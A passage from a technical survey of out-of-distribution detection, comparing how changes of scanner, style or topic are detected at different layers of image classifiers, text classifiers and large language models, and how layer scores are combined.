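Tests with pacemakers and squares can't show how distances respond to a new disease. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical images, comes closer because it partly separates changes of equipment from changes of tissue. One of its classifiers sorts small crops from microscope slides of tumours into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. Two test sets differ from the training data mainly in the scanner. Two others share the training data's laboratory, scanner and stain but show a different type of tumour.

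The table compares AUROC for Lee and colleagues' weighted sum over all layers with AUROC for Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer alone.

| Test set | What changed | All layers | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Scanner | 98.56% | 56.89% |
| 1c | Scanner | 99.82% | 60.31% |
| 5 | Tumour type | 71.50% | 63.67% |
| 7 | Tumour type | 73.78% | 52.45% |

Adding the earlier layers made the scanner changes almost perfectly detectable, whereas detection from the penultimate layer alone was not far above chance. The earlier layers helped much less with the new tumours. The detector wrongly flagged 3.6% of ordinary cells when set to catch 95% of the cells from scanner 1b, and 84.1% when set to catch 95% of those from tumour set 5. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the all-layer detector's success comes from detecting covariate shift, which is more likely to show in early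 layers as changes in edges and colours.

That supports the first half of the common view but not the second, because the penultimate layer also did worse than the full sum on new tumours. The comparison somewhat favours the full sum, because Gutbrod and colleagues fitted its weights on OOD validation images that included the new tumour types, while the penultimate-layer detector was not fitted on such images.

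The tumour sets are also an imperfect test of semantic shift. The classifier's three labels still apply to a dividing cell from another tumour, so the change of tumour is covariate shift too by the label-set definition, although a pathologist would reasonably call the tumour a new disease.

The benchmark's brain scans do contain diseases outside the classifier's labels, which are "normal" and "Alzheimer's disease". The penultimate layer detected an unfamiliar scanner (92.62%), strokes (94.65%) and brain tumours (93.80%) about equally well, and the sum over all layers reached at least 98.47% on each. But the stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, so differences in equipment or processing may have made them easier to detect.

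In surgical video, distances from an instrument classifier detected medium smoke with an AUROC of 45.67% using all layers and 38.25% using the penultimate layer, so smoky frames tended to lie closer to the training data than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network's features mostly represent the instruments and hardly encode smoke elsewhere in the picture. The choice of videos may also have contributed. The clear test frames come from an operation not used in training, while four of the five operations in the smoke test set also supplied training frames. A smoky frame could therefore lie close to the training data because it shows a patient who also appears there.

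Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on the depth at which each change is visible. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, they refitted Lee and colleagues' weights using one OOD dataset at a time. The weights favoured shallow layers for the microscope slides, intermediate layers for the surgical videos and deeper layers for ImageNet. They differed even between two sets of new classes for the same ImageNet classifier. These results extend the conflict between squares and rings to real datasets, though most of these datasets mix new content with new equipment. On ImageNet, the weighted sum had an average AUROC of only 54.41%, compared with 89.83% for the penultimate layer alone.

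Krumpl and colleagues join the layers before measuring any distance, so they don't have to choose weights. Their method, PRISM, averages each channel, rescales each layer's vector to length 1 and places the vectors end to end. It then finds the 512 main directions of variation in the training data and multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part outside them. It needs no OOD examples. Across the three medical tasks, its average AUROC was 94.86%, compared with 83.51% for the penultimate layer and 98.41% for the weighted sum tuned on OOD data. These averages include very easy cases, such as ImageNet photographs shown to a classifier of tumour cells, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods detect subtle changes of scanner or disease.

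## Text with a new style or a new topic

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image models. The same two kinds of shift occur for text classifiers, and researchers have tested several detectors on each, but they have rarely compared layers. The clearest contrast they have found is between a language model before and after it is trained to classify.

### Background shift and semantic shift

Papers on text usually call covariate shift "background shift" or "non-semantic shift". The style, source or genre changes, but the labels still apply. For example, book reviews are a background shift for a classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. Semantic shift still means new classes, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Both examples come from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), which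 divides a text's features into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't.

They compared two detectors. The first uses the highest class probability from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to classify the ID texts. The second uses the perplexity of the text under GPT-2, a model that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same texts without labels. For a text of $T$ tokens,

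$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A high perplexity means that the text was hard to predict. Perplexity is a density score because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

The two scores should respond to different shifts. If the two sets of features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x) \propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

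The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels, and a change of background wouldn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence. Perplexity depends on every token, including those unrelated to the label.

An invented example shows why perplexity may miss a new topic. Suppose the tokens in an ordinary 100-token request have an average negative log probability of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20. If a new topic adds two tokens with negative log probabilities of 6, the average rises to 3.06 and the perplexity only to 21. If a new style instead raises every token's negative log probability by 1, the perplexity rises to 55.

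The results mostly fit this prediction. The table gives AUROC for some of the pairs of datasets.

| Training texts | OOD texts | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Background | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| SST-2 | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| News, five categories | News, 36 other categories | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
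| DBPedia, four classes | DBPedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs but worse on both semantic pairs. Confidence was close to chance on Yelp, which is hardly a failing because the SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on its own test set (93.8%).

A simple classifier that only counts words, trained on examples of both ID and OOD texts, also detected the background shifts, reaching at least 96.7% on all 12 background pairs. Detecting these shifts therefore doesn't require a deep network, just as a simple pixel score was enough to detect badly resized photographs.

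### Adding text and removing classes

Arora, Huang and He also varied each shift separately. For background shift, they appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia for the ID set and online comments for the OOD set. Both sets grew by the same amount, so the OOD texts couldn't be detected by their length. Adding more text improved detection with perplexity much more than detection with classifier confidence.

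One experiment on semantic shift started with the 40 most common categories of a news dataset as in-distribution and moved ten at a time out of training. Classifier confidence responded more strongly than perplexity. This result is a little harder to interpret than the one for background shift, because removing classes also makes the classifier's task easier, which could itself improve detection.

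Arora, Huang and He also found cases where both detectors fail. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the OOD examples had the phrase "and true is true" added five times. AUROC was 51.6% for classifier confidence and 19.6% for perplexity. Repetition makes text easy to predict, so the altered examples tended to have lower perplexity than the unaltered ones.

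The two scores come from different models, and neither is a distance at a layer. The experiments show that a detector can work better on one kind of shift than the other, but they don't show where in a network either shift can be detected.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured distances in RoBERTa's last layer before and after fine-tuning the model on the ID classes. RoBERTa produces one vector per token at each layer, and the researchers used the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which the classifier also uses.

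The experiments covered four background shifts (between two sets of film reviews and between two sets of toxic comments) and four semantic shifts (in news topics and in requests to digital assistants). The table gives average FPR95, here the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted as in-distribution.

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.9% | 56.9% |
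| Mahalanobis, pretrained features | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained features | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned features | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Fine-tuning made both distances much better at detecting new classes and much worse at detecting a new background. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the decline in background detection to fine-tuning's effect on general features of language that the classification task doesn't need. As fine-tuning on SST-2 went on, the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell, and probes became less accurate at reading a text's length and at telling whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order.

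With SST-2 as the ID set, Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.01% of IMDB reviews as ID before fine-tuning and 91.28% afterwards. Length may explain much of the result for these film reviews, since SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230. The pretrained features did much less well on toxic comments, accepting 44.4% of Wikipedia comments when tweets were ID and 73.7% of tweets when Wikipedia comments were ID. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) calls pretrained language models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection in its subtitle, which fits the results for film reviews but not those for toxic comments.

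GNOME, their own method, combines the two Mahalanobis distances. Like Anthony and Kamnitsas's multi-branch detector, it first standardises each distance, using its mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ on held-out ID texts:

$$\mathrm{GNOME}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_{pre}^2(x)-m_{pre}}{s_{pre}} + \frac{D_{ft}^2(x)-m_{ft}}{s_{ft}}\right)$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues flip the sign, so a high score means an ordinary text. GNOME needs no OOD examples, but both models must process every text. It is slightly worse than the better of the two Mahalanobis distances on each kind of shift, but it avoids the large failures of either one. Its average FPR95 over all eight tests was 36.5%, versus 44.6% for the best earlier method. Using the larger of the two standardised distances instead of their average gave slightly worse results (38.3% for background shift and 37.9% for semantic shift).

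Both distances come from the last layer, so the contrast is between stages of training rather than layers. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for images when they fine-tuned DINOv2, which is consistent with features collapsing during supervised training. Before fine-tuning, distances in the last layer of a text model can work well for detecting a change of style.

Trying to preserve the pretrained features during fine-tuning helped only partly. The most effective technique trained the new classification step alone before training the whole network. This lowered FPR95 for background shift from 81.0% to 60.3%, but raised it for semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%.

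### Adding earlier layers

In a smaller experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues varied the layers. They replaced the marker's vector in the pretrained model with an average over all tokens, taken either from the last layer alone or from the first and last layers together. Including the first layer left FPR95 almost unchanged for background shift (36.1% and 36.0%) but lowered it from 56.4% to 47.5% for semantic shift, the opposite of what the common view predicts.

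A fine-tuned model gave a different result. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) averaged the vectors of all tokens in all 12 layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, then computed Mahalanobis distance using that average. It compared this with the usual distance, which uses the marker's vector in the last layer.

| Training texts | OOD texts | Shift | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, all layers and tokens |
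|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 69.9% | 97.6% |
| SST-2 | Customer reviews | Background | 75.5% | 82.3% |
| News, five categories | Other news categories | Semantic | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Assistant requests | Requests outside its classes | Semantic | 97.6% | 97.9% |

The new average greatly improved detection of IMDB reviews but barely helped with new classes, even on the news dataset, where there was plenty of room for improvement. However, it adds other tokens as well as other layers, and Chen, Bi and colleagues don't separate the two for these tests. They do so for SST-2 against newsgroup posts, which differ in both topic and style. Averaging over tokens in the last layer raised AUROC from 90.5% to 93.2%, using the marker's vector from every layer raised it to 94.3%, and doing both raised it to 99.99%. (Darrin and colleagues instead compute a score at each layer and then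 combine the scores.)

The results for pretrained and fine-tuned models are compatible if fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers. A pretrained model's last layer would still contain information about style, so the first layer would have little to add. After fine-tuning, the earlier layers would still be close to their pretrained state and could supply the style information that the last layer had lost. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained text model, on Amazon reviews, the features changed much more in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

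If this explanation is right, early layers' advantage on background shift depends on the model's training history as well as on what those layers naturally encode.

### Smoothness between layers

Jelenić and colleagues developed BLOOD, a detector that scores the step from one layer to the next instead of the activations at a single layer. They expected fine-tuning to make these steps smooth for texts like the training data, meaning that a small change in one layer's output would cause only a small change in the next layer's output. They expected the steps to stay less smooth for other texts.

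Write $h_\ell$ for the features at layer $\ell$ and $J_\ell$ for the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to them. The score is

$$\phi_\ell(x) = \lVert J_\ell\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1,i}}{\partial h_{\ell,j}}\right)^2$$

and a high value suggests an OOD text. For example, a step that doubles one feature and halves another has a score of $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$, while a step that triples both has a score of 18. Computing every derivative would be slow, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum. For random vectors $v$ and $w$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1,

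$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top J_\ell v)^2\big] = \lVert J_\ell\rVert_F^2$$

They average 50 such samples. Unlike distance-based detectors, BLOOD doesn't need access to the training data.

The semantic shift test used half of the topics in a newsgroup dataset for training and the other half as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The background shift test used SST-2 for training and Yelp reviews as OOD data. The table gives AUROC.

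| Network | Shift | BLOOD, last step | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Semantic | 61.6% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa | Background | 62.7% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| ELECTRA | Semantic | 62.5% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| ELECTRA | Background | 59.4% | 43.0% | 39.3% |

BLOOD beat all the other detectors on background shift and did worse than most on semantic shift. Its own AUROC was about the same for both kinds of shift, and with ELECTRA it was slightly lower for background shift. Jelenić and colleagues' conclusion that BLOOD is more effective on background shift is therefore true mainly in comparison with the other detectors. Those detectors did badly on Yelp, perhaps because its reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion, which would make the classifier more confident than on SST-2.

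These figures use only the last step between layers, so they don't show where each shift is easiest to detect. They do show that a background shift can leave a weak trace near the output of a fine-tuned model. In a separate test, the OOD sentences came from a large and varied collection of text and mixed changes of topic and style. The last step alone did better than the average over all steps in 13 of 16 combinations of network and training set.

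### Layers of large language models

Recent studies of large language models have looked for style and topic at different depths, mostly using probes and summaries of activations. None of those described here measures the same distance at every layer for each kind of shift separately, so they provide no direct equivalent of the layer-by-layer curves for image classifiers.

*Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) fits the common view best. The researchers gave Phi-3-mini, a 32-layer model, questions on mathematics, medicine and law from several datasets and in different prompt formats. They measured the standard deviation of the activations at each layer. Within a subject, the curves for different formats and datasets varied up to about layer 16, especially for law, and were more stable after that. The researchers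 conclude that deeper layers maintain a representation of the subject that changes little with prompt style.

A standard deviation is a crude summary because, like the energy score, it does not show which features are active. A change of format could therefore activate different features without affecting the curve, though a distance at a deep layer might still detect the change.

Probes give a less tidy picture of style:

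- *Grammar.* In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025), the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical text was clearest in layers 3 and 4. The same work found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model departed from a steady progression towards more abstract features.
- *Style of translation.* *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025) used probes on Gemma 2 2B to predict from a prompt which style the model's translation would have. Accuracy peaked at about 95% in the intermediate layers.
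- *A user's writing style.* In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), probes distinguished users' own texts from a model's neutral versions with an AUROC above 85% at every layer, and did better in later layers.

The last result fits least well with the idea that style is an early-layer feature. But the neutral texts were all machine-written, so the probes may have learned to tell human from machine writing in general. Probes also train on labelled examples of each style, whereas a distance-based detector has to detect a new style without labelled examples of it.

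In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used sparse autoencoders to list the ten most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Texts on the same topic shared few of these features in the early layers and the most in the middle layers. The features in the late layers were more specific to each text. Shaheen and Mendelson acknowledge that shared features don't necessarily distinguish one topic from another.

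Shaheen and Mendelson's detector learns from in-distribution (ID) texts how often each feature at one layer is active when a given feature at the next layer is active, and gives high scores to unusual combinations. AUROC was 88% to 98% for unseen news topics and 97.0% for new kinds of request in one assistant dataset, but only 73.9% in another dataset with 150 narrowly defined classes. Some errors on news came from ambiguous labels. When business news was ID, for example, the technology articles with the lowest scores were mainly about company finances. Shaheen and Mendelson average the score over all layers and don't test a change of style alone, so we can't tell from these figures whether topic and style are best detected at different depths.

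*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two shifts most directly. The study treated 38 kinds of customer request to a bank as ID and tested detection on 39 new kinds of request and on 500 paraphrases of the familiar kinds. At the selected layer, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 70% for the new kinds and 100% for the paraphrases. With the threshold set on ID requests, the detector rejected only 18% of requests of the new kinds but all of the paraphrases, which a bank's assistant should answer.

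This resembles the result for ImageNet classifiers, which gave sketches of familiar objects more unusual scores than photographs of new objects. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model, wrote all the paraphrases, so the distance may have detected machine-written text and might be less sensitive to paraphrases written by people. Li, Wang and colleagues used a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD examples to choose the layer, and computed distances only there. It is therefore unknown whether distances at another layer would have flagged the new requests but not the paraphrases.

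## Combining the scores of many layers

When nobody knows which layer will detect the next shift, a detector can measure distance at every layer and combine the distances. Lee and colleagues learned the weights for this combination from OOD examples, which a deployed system lacks. Other combination rules need only ID data, but each works well for some patterns of layer scores and badly for others.

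### Sum, maximum and Fisher's method

Distances at different layers have different scales, so the first step is usually to standardise them, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did for X-rays. Write $s_\ell$ for the standardised score at layer $\ell$, so that a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the ID average. Three simple ways to combine $L$ such scores are

$$S_{sum} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell, \qquad S_{max} = \max_\ell s_\ell, \qquad S_{Fisher} = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log q_\ell$$

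Here $q_\ell$ is the layer's p-value, the share of ID inputs that score at least as high at that layer. Fisher's method is a standard way to pool the results of separate statistical tests.

In an invented example, four layers have scores that are independent and Gaussian for ID inputs. A change of sensor gives the scores (5, 1, 0, 0), and a new class gives (0, 0, 1, 5). Each threshold in the table produces false alarms on 5% of ID inputs.

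| Rule | Threshold | Sensor change | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.29 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum | 2.23 | 5 | 5 |
| Fisher | 15.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

All three rules flag both inputs but can't distinguish them, because the order of the scores doesn't affect the result. Anthony and Kamnitsas's separate thresholds by depth would preserve the difference.

If the network has 50 layers and the other 46 scores are all zero, the sums are still 6, but the threshold for the sum grows with the square root of the number of layers, to about 11.6, so the sum rule misses both inputs. Fisher's method also misses them, with a score of 100.4 against a threshold of 124.3. The threshold for the maximum rises only to 3.08, so the maximum rule still detects both.

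Real scores would vary around zero, so in the next table 48 of the 50 scores vary as they do for ID inputs, and the other two are fixed at 5 and 1. The table also includes a shift that raises all 50 scores by half a standard deviation. It shows the share of shifted inputs that each rule detects.

| Shift | Sum | Fisher | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 5 and 1 at two layers | 21% | 64% | nearly 100% |
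| Every score raised by 0.5 | 97% | 94% | 22% |

Taking the maximum of the layers' scores works best when the signal is strong at a few layers, while summing the scores works best when the signal is weak but present at every layer. Fisher's method is a compromise between the two.

### Correlated layers

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so real layer scores are not independent. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum is

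$$\mathrm{Var}(S_{sum}) = L + L(L-1)\rho$$

With four layers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the sum rises from 4 to 10 and the correct threshold from 3.29 to 5.20. The old threshold would wrongly flag about 15% of ID inputs. At a correlation of 0.8, the correct threshold is 6.07, so the sum misses both the sensor change and the new class.

Correlation between layers' scores can also make detection easier if the detector accounts for it. When scores normally rise and fall together, a score of 5 at one layer and 0 at the next is unusual. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the score vector, $s^\top R^{-1}s$, measures how unusual a combination is, where $R$ is the correlation matrix of the scores. Its 5% threshold for four Gaussian scores is 9.49.

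| Scores | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 5) | 26.0 | 37.6 | 87.6 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 16.0 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

As the correlation grows, both of the original inputs become easier to detect this way. But an input that raises every score by 2 starts to look ordinary, even though its sum of 8 is above the threshold at every correlation in the table.

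### P-values for channels, layers and images

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, build a detector from p-values alone, without computing a distance. To compare an image with one class, it works as follows:

1. Take each channel's largest activation and find how extreme it is among training images of that class, in either direction. This gives a p-value per channel.
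2. Combine the $n$ channels of a layer with Simes' test, $\min_i \frac{n}{i}q_{(i)}$, where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value. A few very unusual channels are enough to make the result small.
3. Compare the result with the same quantity for training images, which gives a p-value per layer.
4. Combine the layers with Fisher's method, and compare the total with the totals of held-out ID images to get a final p-value.

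Step 4 sets the threshold from the totals of real images, so the threshold doesn't depend on the layers being independent. Correlation between layers can still make shifts harder to detect.

To guarantee the false-alarm rate, the detector has to run this test against every class and keep the largest p-value. Haroush and colleagues mostly use a version that needs less computation because it tests only the class the network predicts. A wrong prediction can then cause a false alarm. With a nominal rate of 5% and a classifier that is 94% accurate, their upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 10.7%.

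Haroush and colleagues tested their multi-layer detector on 18 combinations of Lee and colleagues' networks and datasets, setting the threshold on ID test images so that the actual false-alarm rate was 5%. The detector caught 96.4% of OOD images on average, compared with 86.1% for Lee and colleagues' detector, which was tuned on adversarial images. When Haroush and colleagues used a single layer near the end of the network, their best result was 64.7%.

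Twelve of the 18 combinations use TinyImageNet or LSUN as the OOD set, and the versions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark contain resizing noise. A detector that uses the largest activation in each channel is well suited to finding this noise, so the average probably overstates how well it would detect new objects. It also detected 99.0% of SVHN's house-number images with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but those images differ from CIFAR-10 in appearance as well as in the objects they show.

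Fisher's method combined layers slightly better than Simes' test (96.4% against 95.3%), which Haroush and colleagues take as a sign that abnormal activations tend to spread through the network. Fisher's method worked less well on DenseNet, whose layers reuse earlier outputs directly. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as ID, the detector caught 83.7% of SVHN images, while an older detector based on products of channel activations caught 89.3%. Haroush and colleagues suspect that strongly correlated layers increased the variance of Fisher's score.

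They also expect early layers to contribute little when OOD images closely resemble the training data, and giving the final layer more weight improved detection in such cases. No test can be the most powerful against every shift, so they suggest keeping several specialised detectors and adding more as new kinds of OOD input appear.

### Anomaly detectors on layer scores

Another option is to treat an input's layer scores as features and run an ordinary anomaly detector on them. Darrin and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023). For each class, they computed the scores of the training texts at every layer and fitted an anomaly detector to the resulting vectors. A new text gets one anomaly score per class, and the lowest is its final score.

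One of the anomaly detectors is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, with unusual points needing fewer. Another is a data depth, which projects the points onto random directions and measures how close the new point is to the middle of each projection. The table gives average AUROC over about 180 pairs of datasets and several networks.

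| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean of layers | Isolation forest | Data depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 81% |
| Cosine similarity to closest training text | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Data depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 82% |

Averaging Mahalanobis distances over all layers was much worse than using the last layer alone. The average uses raw distances, so layers with large values can outweigh the others. The isolation forest did better than the last layer alone for all three scores, though only narrowly for two of them.

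The combination that reached 99% beat an oracle that picks the best single layer for each test set. But Darrin and colleagues found it by comparing many combinations on the same benchmark, so the isolation forest's steadier gains may better predict performance elsewhere. The OOD texts come from other datasets and often differ in both topic and style, so the results don't show which kind of shift became easier to detect.

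Guglielmo and Masana tried the same idea on images and mostly failed to improve on the logits. They computed the energy at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then scored the vector of energies by its Mahalanobis distance, its distance to the nearest training vectors, or the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input). The table compares AUROC for these methods, the energy of the logits alone, and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector based on Lee and colleagues' method.

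| Detector | CIFAR-100 | Digits | Near-OOD average | Far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 86.36% | 94.32% | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Layer energies, nearest neighbours | 83.69% | 92.81% | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| Layer energies, autoencoder | 80.42% | 89.31% | 81.77% | 86.24% |
| Layer energies, Mahalanobis | 66.03% | 99.05% | 66.53% | 87.59% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 61.29% | 99.17% | 60.43% | 73.90% |

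The vector of energies includes the energy of the logits, so adding the other layers made average detection worse. (Guglielmo and Masana write that the nearest-neighbour version beat the logits on digits, house numbers and textures, but by their own figures it was the Mahalanobis version that did.)

Both Mahalanobis detectors detect handwritten digits almost perfectly but do badly on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like CIFAR-10's. This would be expected if most layers respond to appearance and their ordinary variation hides weaker evidence of a new class, as in the 50-layer example. But that doesn't explain the multi-layer detector's AUROC of 52.47% on close-ups of textures, which also look different from CIFAR-10. Guglielmo and Masana suggest another cause, that hidden features don't follow the Gaussian distribution the detector assumes.

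### Joining features before measuring distance

A distance discards the direction the features moved, so combining distances can miss an inconsistency between layers. Suppose two layers each have one standardised feature, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. One input has the values (1.5, 1.5) and another has (1.5, −1.5). Neither value is unusual at its own layer, but the second combination is very rare. The table shows squared Mahalanobis distances for three ways of using both layers.

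| Method | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two layers' distances | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average the features, then measure | 2.4 | 0 |
| Place the features side by side, then measure | 2.4 | 45 |

Only the last method detects the inconsistency. Averaging hides it completely here, although with hundreds of features per layer the changes would rarely all cancel.

*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer of a pretrained transformer a calculated weight, mixes the layers' features using these weights, and measures one Mahalanobis distance in the result. *MM++* instead concatenates features, as PRISM did for medical images. *MM++* describes X-Mahalanobis as adding up separate layer scores, which doesn't match Wei and colleagues' own description.

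MM++ first rescales each layer's features to length 1. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) had tested this rescaling on 44 models and found that it consistently improved Mahalanobis distance. The lengths of feature vectors can vary strongly between classes, which conflicts with the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix.

MM++ always uses the penultimate layer and by default adds one intermediate layer, which it chooses without OOD data. For each layer, it measures how evenly within-class variation is spread over the available directions, using an entropy divided by the number of features. It then picks the layer where this value drops most sharply from the layer before.

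A comparison on a vision transformer, measured in AUROC, shows which shifts the extra layer helps detect. The ID data are ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

| OOD images | Final features only, rescaled | MM++ | X-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 74.86% | 84.35% | 83.96% |
| Known classes, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 87.22% | 88.84% | 88.49% |
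| Known classes, new photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 59.52% | 60.78% | 58.36% |
| New classes (NINCO) | 90.37% | 91.34% | 94.98% |
| New classes (OpenImage-O) | 95.81% | 96.43% | 98.21% |

MM++ improved detection by 9.5 points for corrupted images and by less than 2 points for everything else in the table. This supports the view that intermediate layers contain extra information about corruption. But if a system should still label corrupted images of known classes, detecting more of them means more false alarms. X-Mahalanobis also improved the detection of new classes, but it fine-tunes the classifier too, so the improvement may not come from the extra layers.

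Joining layers also makes the covariance matrix harder to estimate, because two layers of 768 features need a matrix with about 1.2 million distinct entries. MM++ uses shrinkage, which replaces the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ by

$$(1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\,\bar\lambda I$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance and a formula sets $\gamma$ from the ID data. Without shrinkage, adding the intermediate layer raised AUROC on ImageNet-C only from 74.86% to 76.09%. A third layer made detection worse than two, and five layers were only slightly better than two on ImageNet-V2.

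With the full ImageNet as ID and five other OOD sets, X-Mahalanobis had the best average AUROC at 94.30%, followed by MM++ at 92.18% and the rescaled final features at 89.82%. MM++ gained most on textures (89.26% to 97.00%) and lost slightly on iNaturalist (98.76% to 98.43%).

### Averaging a few layers

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, single intermediate layers rarely beat the last layer. Averaging the scores of several layers clearly helped the smaller CLIP models but made little difference for transformers trained on class labels.

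For CLIP, each layer's score is how confidently the image's features match the text of one class name. The method averages the scores of up to five layers, always including the last. To choose the layers without OOD data, it makes a histogram of the averaged scores of ID images for each combination and picks the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the scores are concentrated in few bins. This concentration helps only if OOD scores fall elsewhere, which can't be checked without OOD data. In a test of selection rules, layers chosen at random did about as well on average, though much less consistently.

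With ImageNet as ID, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets fell from 45.6% to 29.0% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 42.3% to 30.7% for ViT-B/16, but barely changed for the larger ViT-L/14 (37.2% to 37.1%). For ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell sharply on textures, from 57.3% to 25.5%, but rose on the scenes of the SUN dataset, from 37.4% to 45.6%.

Besides helping with images that look unusual, fusion raised AUROC on NINCO's new classes from 73.5% to 81.0%. *Mysteries of the Deep* attributes CLIP's advantage to layers that have different features but often agree on the class, so each adds information without contradicting the rest. In transformers trained on class labels, the early layers give almost every class the same probability, so they add little. Even for CLIP, three to six layers worked best, and the best combination depended on the ID dataset.

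*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) scores an input using the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage, it rescales the features to length 1 and takes their highest cosine similarity to any class mean. The score is the average of these three similarities. Equal weights worked better than giving extra weight to any one stage, and the three stages together beat the penultimate layer alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

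The table compares their AUROC with that of the highest class probability, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| ID images | OOD images | Highest class probability | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.76% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.60% | 98.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.62% | 74.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.92% | 95.52% |
| ImageNet | Places | 77.48% | 77.68% |
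| ImageNet | Textures | 74.78% | 96.08% |

The method's large gains were on house numbers and textures, which look unlike the training images. On new classes that look similar to the training images, it did slightly worse than a score that uses only the output, though it was 8 points worse on CIFAR-10 images with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

### Feature geometry and Mahalanobis distance

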